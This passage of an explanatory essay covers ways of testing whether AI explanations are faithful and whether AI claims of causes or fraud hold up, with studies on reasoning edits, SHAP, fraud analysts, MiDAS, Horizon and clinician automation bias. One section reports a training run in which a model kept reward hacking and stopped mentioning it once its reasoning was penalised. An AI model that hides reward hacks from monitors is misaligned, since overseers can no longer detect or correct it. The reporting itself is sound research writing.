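The engineers at the shop can do a simpler version by hand. They make a copy of the logs in which the backup starts at 3:08, an hour after the slowdown, and ask the AI the same question ten times with each version, each time in a new conversation. If it names the backup as the cause 9 times with the real logs and 2 times with the altered ones, the start time clearly matters to its answer. If the start time had no effect, a difference at least that large in this direction would occur about 0.3% of the time. If the AI names the backup 9 times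 with both versions, the engineers should ignore what its explanation says about timing. The shop's manager could run this test too, once an engineer had altered the log and checked that the original start time didn't appear anywhere else.

The engineers could also ask the AI which change in the logs would make it blame the release, then make that change and see whether the AI does blame it. Models may be poor at this. Purkayastha and colleagues asked models for the smallest realistic change to a medical case that would make another answer correct. MedGemma succeeded in one case by raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of the blood thinner heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. GPT-4o mini failed in another when it changed a man with inflamed bowels into a woman and its answer stayed the same. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts worked. MedGemma succeeded 63.3% of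 the time, and the other five models averaged about 18%. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma, judged whether the changes were realistic. GPT-4o mini made most of these judgements, including some about its own changes, and no doctor checked them.

### Editing the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning determines the answer, changing it should change the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this in *RFEval* on 12 open models with 7,186 problems in fields such as maths, code and law. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

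To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion, with and without the inserted argument, unless the model openly identified what was wrong and changed course. Second, the inserted argument had to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, for example when a model accepted the flawed argument and then gave a different answer without explanation.

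A person who reads such a silent correction sees an argument for one cause followed by a conclusion that names another. But most of the inconsistencies appeared only after somebody had tampered with the reasoning, so the 49.7% doesn't measure how often ordinary explanations are false. The definition is also strict, since a model that spotted the flaw, pointed it out and kept its original conclusion throughout would fail because the inserted argument had changed nothing.

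Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness once Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and tasks. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful either. Faithfulness rose from 42% to 73% between the smaller and larger Qwen3 models, but fell from 32% to 27.5% between the smaller and larger versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Training may matter more. In two families of models, adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points.

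In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited checklists and other structured steps instead of free-form reasoning. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, with points for each item, and then gives a total. Changing an item from true to false leaves only one correct total, so nobody has to judge whether the model responded correctly. Other tasks used answers to fact-checking questions, database queries, and step-by-step records of a program's variables.

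The 12 models often gave a result that matched their own steps, then failed to update it when those steps were edited. In fact-checking, the verdict matched the model's original checklist about 72% of the time, but the verdicts before and after the edit both matched their checklists only 49% of the time. The gap between these two rates averaged 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks and was smaller on the database queries. Telling the models to prioritize the edited steps had limited and inconsistent effects.

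The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. An engineer who corrects a mistake in an AI's checklist therefore can't count on the AI to correct its conclusion.

The gap almost disappeared when an ordinary program calculated the result from the model's checklist. Much of the gap had come from the model's difficulty with the calculation. In the programming task, however, the larger Qwen models seemed to ignore the edited steps and work out the result from the code. That is unfaithful to the steps, though it may be a sensible way to get the right answer.

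An AI at the shop could similarly fill in a checklist with items such as "the backup used the same disk" and "the slowdown began after the backup", and a fixed rule could produce the verdict from those items alone. The engineers could check each item against the logs, but the AI could still fill in the items to suit a cause it already favoured.

Most users can't edit a model's reasoning. Han and colleagues note that commercial systems often prevent it, and that models given the flawed argument in an ordinary message tended to treat it as the user's opinion. Editing the logs instead works with any system.

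### Feature scores and the choice of comparison

Many fraud-detection systems give a score instead of written reasons, and separate software then estimates how much each feature of a transaction contributed to that score. A common method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a reward among players. It adds the features in every possible order, records how much each one changes the score, and averages the changes for each feature.

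Suppose a model scores payments from 0 to 100 for risk of fraud, using only their size and the device they came from.

| | Known device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 2 | 20 |
| Large payment | 10 | 80 |

An ordinary payment, small and from a known device, scores 2, while a large payment from a new device scores 80, a difference of 78 points. Changing the size first adds 8 points, and then changing the device adds 70. Changing the device first adds 18 points, and then changing the size adds 60. On average, the size adds 34 points and the device adds 44, so the device is the main reason for the higher score.

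Suppose the payment is instead compared with a typical fraud, in which thieves test a stolen card with a small payment from a new device. The model scores that payment at 20. Both payments come from a new device, so the device contributes nothing, and the size contributes all 60 points of the difference. The main reason has changed even though the model and the payment are the same. Both results are correct, because the first explains why the payment looks riskier than an ordinary one and the second explains why it looks riskier than a typical fraud.

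In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) found this effect with real card payments. They explained one fraudulent transaction by comparing it with either only normal transactions or only fraudulent ones. The top features were fairly stable for simple models, such as logistic regression, but changed more for random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. They found no obvious standard comparison for fraud, so an investigator who receives a list of reasons should ask what the transaction was compared with.

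SHAP handles redundant evidence better than removing one reason at a time. It adds the reasons in different orders and averages the credit each one gets. For the model that diagnoses a heart attack from any of three tests, the first test added gets all the credit, so each test averages one third. But SHAP takes a lot of calculation. Psychoula and colleagues used 24 features, which have almost 17 million possible combinations, so the software has to approximate. Even then, explaining one transaction took from about 4 seconds to over 5 minutes, depending on the model and the amount of comparison data.

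A high SHAP score means that a feature strongly influenced the model's output, but it doesn't establish what happened in the world. If a new device raised the fraud score by 44 points, the customer may simply have bought a new phone.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of a shortcut is easier than any of these tests, but training can make those signs disappear. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from Google's products, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share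 of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the model's words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

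An AI that diagnoses outages could learn to hide a shortcut in the same way. If its training penalised reasoning such as "incident reports usually blame the backup", it might stop writing this but still blame the backup for that reason. The engineers could detect the shortcut by altering the logs to rule out the backup and checking whether the AI still blamed it.

### Whether the AI's real reasons matter

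Bolla and colleagues argue that a doctor who relies on an AI's recommendation must be able to trust its reasoning as well as its answer. Han and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone cannot justify trust. On this view, people should establish that an explanation is faithful before they rely on the claim. The nursing example supports this view, because an employer who read only the explanations would not have known that gender decided who got the job.

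The opposing view is that faithfulness matters mainly for predicting how the AI will behave in new cases. Engineers who can pause the backup, for example, don't need to know why the AI named it. They can also check the cited evidence on its own merits, since a disk record showing the backup using most of the disk is just as informative if the AI never used that record. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld likewise argue that explanations help people when they make an answer easier to verify.

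The opposing view is more convincing when people can test the cause or check the cited records. Faithfulness matters more when people have to take the AI's word for something, such as its judgement that a combination of symptoms is typical of a disease. If the AI actually based that judgement on the patient's age, the doctor is relying on a different argument from the one the AI gave.

People who can test every claim still need to know when the AI is likely to start failing. Bolla and colleagues compare the AI to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams until a case depends on a subtle change in the ECG. An AI that names backups as the cause by default will keep doing so after the shop moves them to a separate disk, and the engineers will be slower to notice the error because of its good record.

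## Checking a claim of fraud

Engineers lose some time if an AI wrongly blames a backup for a slow checkout, but an innocent person may lose their savings, job or freedom if it wrongly reports that a customer is using a stolen card or that an employee has taken money. A claim of fraud is also harder to check because fraud requires intent to deceive. Records can show that a payment is unusual or that an account is short, but not what a person intended.

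Investigators can rarely run an experiment. If they suspend an employee and the losses stop, the reason may be that somebody corrected an error in the accounts that same week. Suspension also harms an employee who did nothing wrong.

A guilty person may also make each step look ordinary. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) added 40 invented fraud rings to PaySim, a simulated set of mobile-money transactions. Each ring had five accounts and made six fraudulent transfers. A model that looked at each transfer separately caught 30 of the 39 ring transfers in the test data. When Sharma added information about the accounts' other connections, such as how many people had paid the recipient, the model caught all 39. Its training data included other transfers from the same rings, so it might do worse on a new ring.

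A search that fails to find the missing money should make theft less likely, because an innocent person has no stolen money to find. Investigators may instead conclude that the suspect hid it well, but if they treat a failed search as a sign of concealment, no evidence could refute their argument.

### From a risk score to a phone call

Suppose the online shop receives a large order, placed from a new phone, for delivery to a new address. The obvious explanation is that a regular customer has replaced their phone and is sending a present. The AI claims that a thief has the customer's card.

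*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online retailer handled such orders. A model gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments scoring below 500 (82.1% of them) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Most of the payments that analysts reviewed fell between the two cutoffs. The analysts could see the addresses, the items, the device's location and the card's history. They could approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who would investigate further or contact the customer.

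According to *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025), fraud teams also review a random sample of payments, regardless of their scores. This helps them find new kinds of fraud that the model misses. Wrongly declined payments are harder to discover, because the cardholder has no charge to dispute.

A decline doesn't mean that the retailer thinks fraud is likely. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent payment cost the retailer three times its value, including longer-term harm. Declining an honest one cost 0.8 times its value on average, because some customers would pay another way and most would come back. If *p* is the probability of fraud, declining is cheaper when

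$3p > 0.8(1 - p)$

or when *p* is above about 21%. By these figures, the retailer should decline a payment that is 75% likely to be honest, if it has no time to investigate. The customer can try another card. A 25% chance of guilt would be no basis for a fine or a prosecution, so a score that works well for declining payments may be far too weak for accusing people.

### Three analysts, two experiments

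Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested whether explanations help people check a fraud score. The first, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used real payments from the retailer's review band, sampled so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone and 200 with the model's score as well. They then judged 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: SHAP, which divides credit for a score among the features, and two similar methods, LIME and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that most affected the score.

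The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score added, and 56.5% to 59.7% with both the score and an explanation. The explanations seemed to undo some of the harm done by the score, but the analysts were still less accurate than with the data alone. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were.

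Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the design was too unlike the analysts' real work, so they restored the actual fraud rate in the review band, 15%, and let the analysts escalate payments. They used 500 payments in each condition and added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

They also counted money instead of correct answers. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts managed in any condition. The new measure was the share of possible revenue lost to mistakes:

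$\text{share lost} = \frac{3F + 0.8L}{4V}$

Here *F* is the value of the fraudulent payments the analysts approved, *L* is the value of the honest ones they declined, and *V* is the value of all the honest payments. The 4 represents the sale plus an estimated three times its value in later business. If fraudulent and honest payments were the same size on average, approving everything would lose about 13%.

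| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
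| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster, and this time it raised their accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2%. The explanations did not significantly increase money saved, accuracy or frauds caught, and real explanations did no better than sham ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

The analysts nevertheless reported being certain of 27% to 36% of their decisions with a real explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone. Asking professionals how much they trust an explanation therefore can't show whether it helps them decide correctly. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) used this method with a panel of 24.

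The second experiment is more realistic, but it doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, and they may have learned to ignore the explanations by the end. The payments date from 2019, and the explanations were lists of features rather than the written arguments that language models now produce.

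Such lists might not help because they show an analyst which facts raised the score, and the analyst can already see those facts in the transaction data. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against other data. For example, a note that the card's owner had bought from the new address before would be more useful than a note that the address had raised the score.

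### Language models as fraud investigators

A language model can write a full case report, which makes its claim easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Sharma gave Llama 3.3, an older open model, 60 PaySim transactions, half of them fraudulent, that a conventional model had found hard to classify. The language model could look up the transaction, the conventional model's score and main reasons, the accounts' connections, and the most similar known cases. It classified 39 transactions correctly (65.0%), fewer than the 43 (71.7%) classified correctly by labeling every transaction with a conventional model score of at least 0.5 as fraud.

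The language model overruled the score eight times and was wrong six times, each time giving a coherent written argument. If its overrulings were no better than coin tosses, it would still do at least this badly 14% of the time, so eight cases are too few to establish that it made things worse. But in every case, its reasoning had the same flaw. It called a suspicious transaction innocent because the transaction resembled a known honest one more closely than a known fraud. One such transaction was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 linked to an account that had received money from nine senders. There, the model cited the score as its strongest evidence, then overruled it. It never used its option to refer a case to a person.

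The conventional model had nearly misled Sharma too. It scored 0.998 out of a possible 1 when its data included the senders' account balances. Those balances added up almost exactly in 99.45% of the simulated frauds but only 21.3% of the honest transactions, apparently because of how the simulator worked. Without the balances, the score fell to 0.768. A high score on simulated fraud may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model detects real fraud.

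Shuster and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5 mini. Their system investigated 1,500 borderline alerts in each of two datasets and raised the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by 8.7% to 8.8%. The system could write its own code to search the transaction records. For example, if a purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, it could map the past week's purchases to see whether the cardholder had been travelling. Sharma's system had only four fixed tools, and one of them repeated the score the system was supposed to check. The two studies also used different models and data, but the comparison suggests that an AI investigator is most useful when it can find new evidence.

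AI can also find frauds that people have missed. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) flagged three unusual patterns of card payments at a financial institution. The institution's experts had thought some of the payments were honest, but after reviewing the cases they judged two of the patterns to be fraudulent or highly suspicious. However, they reviewed the cases on the system's own dashboard, so its presentation of the evidence may have influenced them. People also make mistakes without an AI's influence. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13% to 14% of high-risk investments, while language models endorsed almost none. The advisers were judging an offer, though, not whether a particular person had meant to deceive.

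There is little public evidence about how AI systems perform in real fraud investigations. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, found 18 sources on language models in fraud work. Only three included evidence from people using the models, and none tested whether the models' stated confidence matched how often they were right. There was also little research on appeals.

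### MiDAS and the missing weeks

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently, and often to penalise them. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but like an AI fraud detector, it treated discrepancies that had innocent explanations as deceit.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains that MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers had reported for each quarter. If an employer did not say which weeks the wages were for, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13.

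Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter. MiDAS divides this by 13 and assigns $600 to every week, including the seven after the job ended. The worker appears to have hidden $4,200 in wages. A weekly payroll record would show at once that the claim was honest, but the employer has it.

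MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The program's rules counted anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason as guilty of fraud, even if they had denied giving false information. The rules also counted anyone who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post as guilty.

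Many people never saw the questionnaire. It could concern benefits from years earlier, and the agency did not check whether the person's address still worked. The emails that told people to log in did not mention fraud. Failing to answer was therefore very weak evidence of fraud, because an honest person who had stopped checking an old account would not answer either.

One claimant owed the agency $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If people did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

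*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the official review, which covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

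In total, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. An earlier figure of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported, covered only about 22,000 of the computer's decisions.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often detected a real overpayment but misidentified its cause, so the 85% is not the share of discrepancies that didn't exist. A reversal also doesn't prove that a person was honest. According to the court, the reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, since silence could not establish fraud.

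Involving staff reduced the error rate but left it very high. Staff could follow the same rules as the software and so repeat its mistakes. One contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, but that reluctance may have been protecting innocent claimants.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), an interim report, shows what evidence had been missing in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, and it now dropped the accusation unless the employer could supply weekly figures. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the decisive information had arrived after the original decision and was in the agency's files. Checking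 payroll records and talking to the claimant would have prevented most of these errors.

Appeals were not an adequate check, because people had appealed only 4,955 findings, or about 7% of the total. They had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the accusation after the deadline. In a settlement described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency promised to match wages to particular weeks, send its findings by post as well as email, and wait for any appeal before collecting money.

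People sought compensation for years afterwards. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages from the state for most violations of their state constitutional rights, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. But in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of supervisors at the agency because the claimants had not shown that its procedures broke clearly established law, as Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains.

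### Horizon and the missing money

Britain's Post Office accused people of theft when the hidden cause of apparent cash shortfalls was faulty software. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to its branches from 1999, calculated how much cash each branch should have, though it was not AI. When a branch had less, the obvious explanation was that the subpostmaster who ran it had taken the money or made a mistake. In 2019 the High Court found that defects in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had sometimes done so.

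By then, hundreds of people had criminal records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that more than 700 subpostmasters were convicted between 2000 and 2015. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported that progress was still slow in reviewing about 100 other prosecutions of subpostmasters, brought by a government department over benefit fraud.

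Theft and a software defect could both produce a shortfall on the screen, so the shortfall alone could not show which had occurred. If a branch received one pouch containing £8,000 in cash but a fault made the software record it twice, the branch would appear to be missing £8,000. Other records could show whether the missing £8,000 had ever existed.

| Record | If the subpostmaster took £8,000 | If the software counted a pouch twice | Who held it |
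|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's cash balance | £8,000 short | £8,000 short | The branch and the Post Office |
| Cash sent to the branch | Matches Horizon's record of deliveries | One pouch fewer than Horizon recorded | The Post Office |
| Detailed log of Horizon entries | One entry for the pouch | Two entries for the same pouch | Fujitsu |
| List of known software faults | Probably nothing relevant | Possibly the same fault at another branch | Fujitsu |
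| Subpostmaster's bank account | Possibly unexplained deposits | No unexplained deposits | The subpostmaster and the bank |

The delivery records and the detailed log would be the most useful. The bank account is weaker evidence, because a thief might keep the cash at home. The list of faults might be empty because nobody had found this one yet.

Subpostmasters could count their cash and keep their paperwork, but they could not search Fujitsu's logs. The Post Office was much better placed to get the evidence, but it was also the supposed victim and often investigated and prosecuted the case itself. It had little reason to look hard for evidence that would clear the accused, and the law did not require it to begin by proving that Horizon worked.

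### The presumption that computers work

Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that this rule was replaced by a presumption, recommended by the Law Commission, that a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence otherwise. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change and then used it to prosecute subpostmasters.

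The presumption can be overturned. The Expert Witness Institute explains that if the defence shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. This sounds fair when both sides can examine the software, but subpostmasters had to raise that doubt before the Post Office had to prove anything, and they didn't have the records that held the best evidence for it.

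The presumption also makes it easy to confuse the chance that the software makes an error with the chance that an error caused a given shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each make 1,000 entries a day, and one entry in a million creates a false shortfall. The system is right 99.9999% of the time, yet it creates 10 false shortfalls a day, or 3,000 in a year of 300 working days. If theft by subpostmasters causes another 300 shortfalls a year, ten out of eleven shortfalls come from the software. These numbers are invented, but they show why a computer's general reliability is weak evidence of what caused a particular shortfall.

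Even proof that a fraud detector worked correctly would not be enough to establish fraud. MiDAS was following its rules when it spread wages over weeks in which people had not worked. An AI can likewise run as its developers intended and still give an honest customer a high risk score. The court also needs to know how often the system is wrong about people like the accused, and what other evidence supports the claim.

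The presumption was still the law in England and Wales in January 2025, when the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing it. Its proposed scope included evidence generated by AI and other software, but not evidence that a device merely records. The government worried that requiring proof for every device would delay trials, including rape trials, where phone messages are often important. The request for views closed in April 2025, and it is unclear whether the law has changed since, so a defence lawyer should check the current rule before working out what the prosecution has to prove.

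### Source records and a real chance to answer

A person checking an AI's claim of fraud should start with records made before anyone suspected a crime, such as payroll entries, delivery notes, bank statements and the original transaction logs. A summary is not enough, because it may already contain the mistake. Michigan's quarterly wage totals, for example, were accurate but did not show when in the quarter people had earned the money.

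The checker should then compare those records with a source that the suspect system doesn't control. A second Horizon report would repeat any error in the first, but counting the cash pouches sent to the branch could expose it. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports a similar practice among analysts who assess whether crimes are connected. They often checked the AI's suggestions with their usual methods.

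The accused person often knows the missing explanation. They may have bought a new phone, lost a job in the sixth week or received only one pouch of cash. But they can explain this only if they hear the accusation in time and understand it. According to Northern Express (2025), one wrongly accused Michigan claimant fought the case for a year and a half and did not learn its details until the end.

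A useful notice would name the payment, date and amount, say which record contradicts the person's account, and explain how to get a copy of that record. Someone told "You claimed benefits for the week of March 9, but we believe you earned $600 that week" could answer with a dismissal letter. MiDAS's first notice said why the agency thought it had overpaid, for example because the person had quit a job on a particular date. A second notice accused the person of intentionally misleading the agency or concealing information, but neither notice explained why the agency thought this was intentional. Whoever hears the person's answer must also be free to reject the software's conclusion, and penalties should wait for that decision.

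Organisations may object that explaining an accusation will teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. Gabani notes that the same concern limits what they publish about their systems. The objection is reasonable for exact score thresholds or a full list of the features a model uses, but much weaker for the facts of one case. Telling the claimant which week is in dispute reveals almost nothing about how the software finds other people.

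Detailed explanations can also expose private data. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained a program to tell from SHAP values whether a transaction had been in a fraud model's training data. It was right 61.67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They had deliberately made the fraud model prone to memorising its data and trained the attacking program on correctly labelled examples, so this was close to a worst case. Although the experiment did not test whether explanations help people commit fraud, its result is a reason to give the accused the relevant records instead of a long list of feature scores.

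The accused may lie, so their answer also needs checking. If the online shop emails a customer about a suspicious order, a thief who controls the email account can confirm the order. The shop should instead call a phone number the customer gave long before the order. If nobody answers, the shop can hold the parcel, but it has learned very little about who placed the order.

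## What people without expertise can check

When an AI names a cause that a shop manager or a patient didn't expect, often all they can do at first is ask it to explain. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the answer is correct. For this purpose, the paper argues, it hardly matters whether the explanation matches the AI's real reasoning.

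### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Suppose a person has to decide whether there is a way through a maze, and an AI says there is. If the AI says nothing else, the person can either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws a route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, because finding a solution takes very long but checking a proposed one is quick. The person only has to solve the mazes where the AI's route is bad, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

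Tracing a route that an AI draws through a maze can show that there is a way out, but not that there is none. If the route crosses a wall, another may still work, and an AI that says there is no way out has no route to draw. Claims about causes have the same problem. A single record can show that the backup was using the disk, but it can't rule out everything else that might have slowed the checkout.

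Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, including a fraud-analyst experiment, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did no better than whichever of them did better alone. In the other three, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In all five tasks where people could verify the answer, the pair did better than either alone.

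The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five tasks, which Fok and Weld sorted when the results were already known. One of the five is also doubtful. It comes from an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people questioned a language model about hard multiple-choice questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Even so, people could have beaten the model by answering what they already knew and accepting its answer to everything else. That strategy involves no checking, and a manager who knows nothing about databases can't use it.

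People also need a reason to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. The experiments measured overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but on harder ones, where checking a route saved much more work, they reduced overreliance. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when people earned more for a right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If so, the manager will probably do a check that takes ten seconds and skip one that takes an hour. However, an easy check may not help show whether a claimed cause is right, unlike in a maze, where anyone can recognise a valid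 route.

### When extra help does not help

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people know nothing about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then questioned an AI that they knew was usually right. It was right on three of the four. People were right about 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's answer every time.

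In 72 of these conversations, people reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both. Contradictions are therefore worth looking for, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach would fail against a model whose wrong account is consistent.

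In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's research questions were likely to help. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

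Researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever people confirmed one of the AI's supporting statements, they counted that as some evidence for its conclusion. The shop's manager could easily do the same after confirming that the backup restarted at 2:08.

### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Expertise reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

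Doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, and not in the three with sound advice, scores in the affected cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it.

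*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. They were right 62% of the time on their own and significantly less often when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm overall but led clinicians to miss more cases.

Long experience offers some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

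Doctors are especially likely to abandon a correct answer for an AI's wrong one when a source seems to support the AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then read an AI's answer with its citations and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer 23 times out of 25 if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and only 8 times out of 23 if they thought at least one did. The study didn't assign citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

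The same study's figures imply that at least one citation seemed to support the AI in 85% of the questions it got right and 46% of those it got wrong. Apparent support was therefore only about 1.9 times as common when the AI was right. A lack of apparent support was more informative, because it was 3.6 times as common when the AI was wrong.

Bad advice does not always make experts' decisions worse. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have meant choosing one of the best treatments 32% of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56% of the time, compared with 47% for doctors without the AI, a difference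 that could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar but better treatment. But doctors who saw the AI's plan chose that exact plan more often than unaided doctors did (27% against 8%), and the increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor.

The trials of diagnosis are probably a better guide to hidden-cause claims than the trials of treatment. A doctor can improve a bad treatment plan by giving slightly more or less fluid, but an engineer who is told that the backup caused a problem, when the release did, can't correct that answer with a small adjustment.

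### How many passed checks are enough

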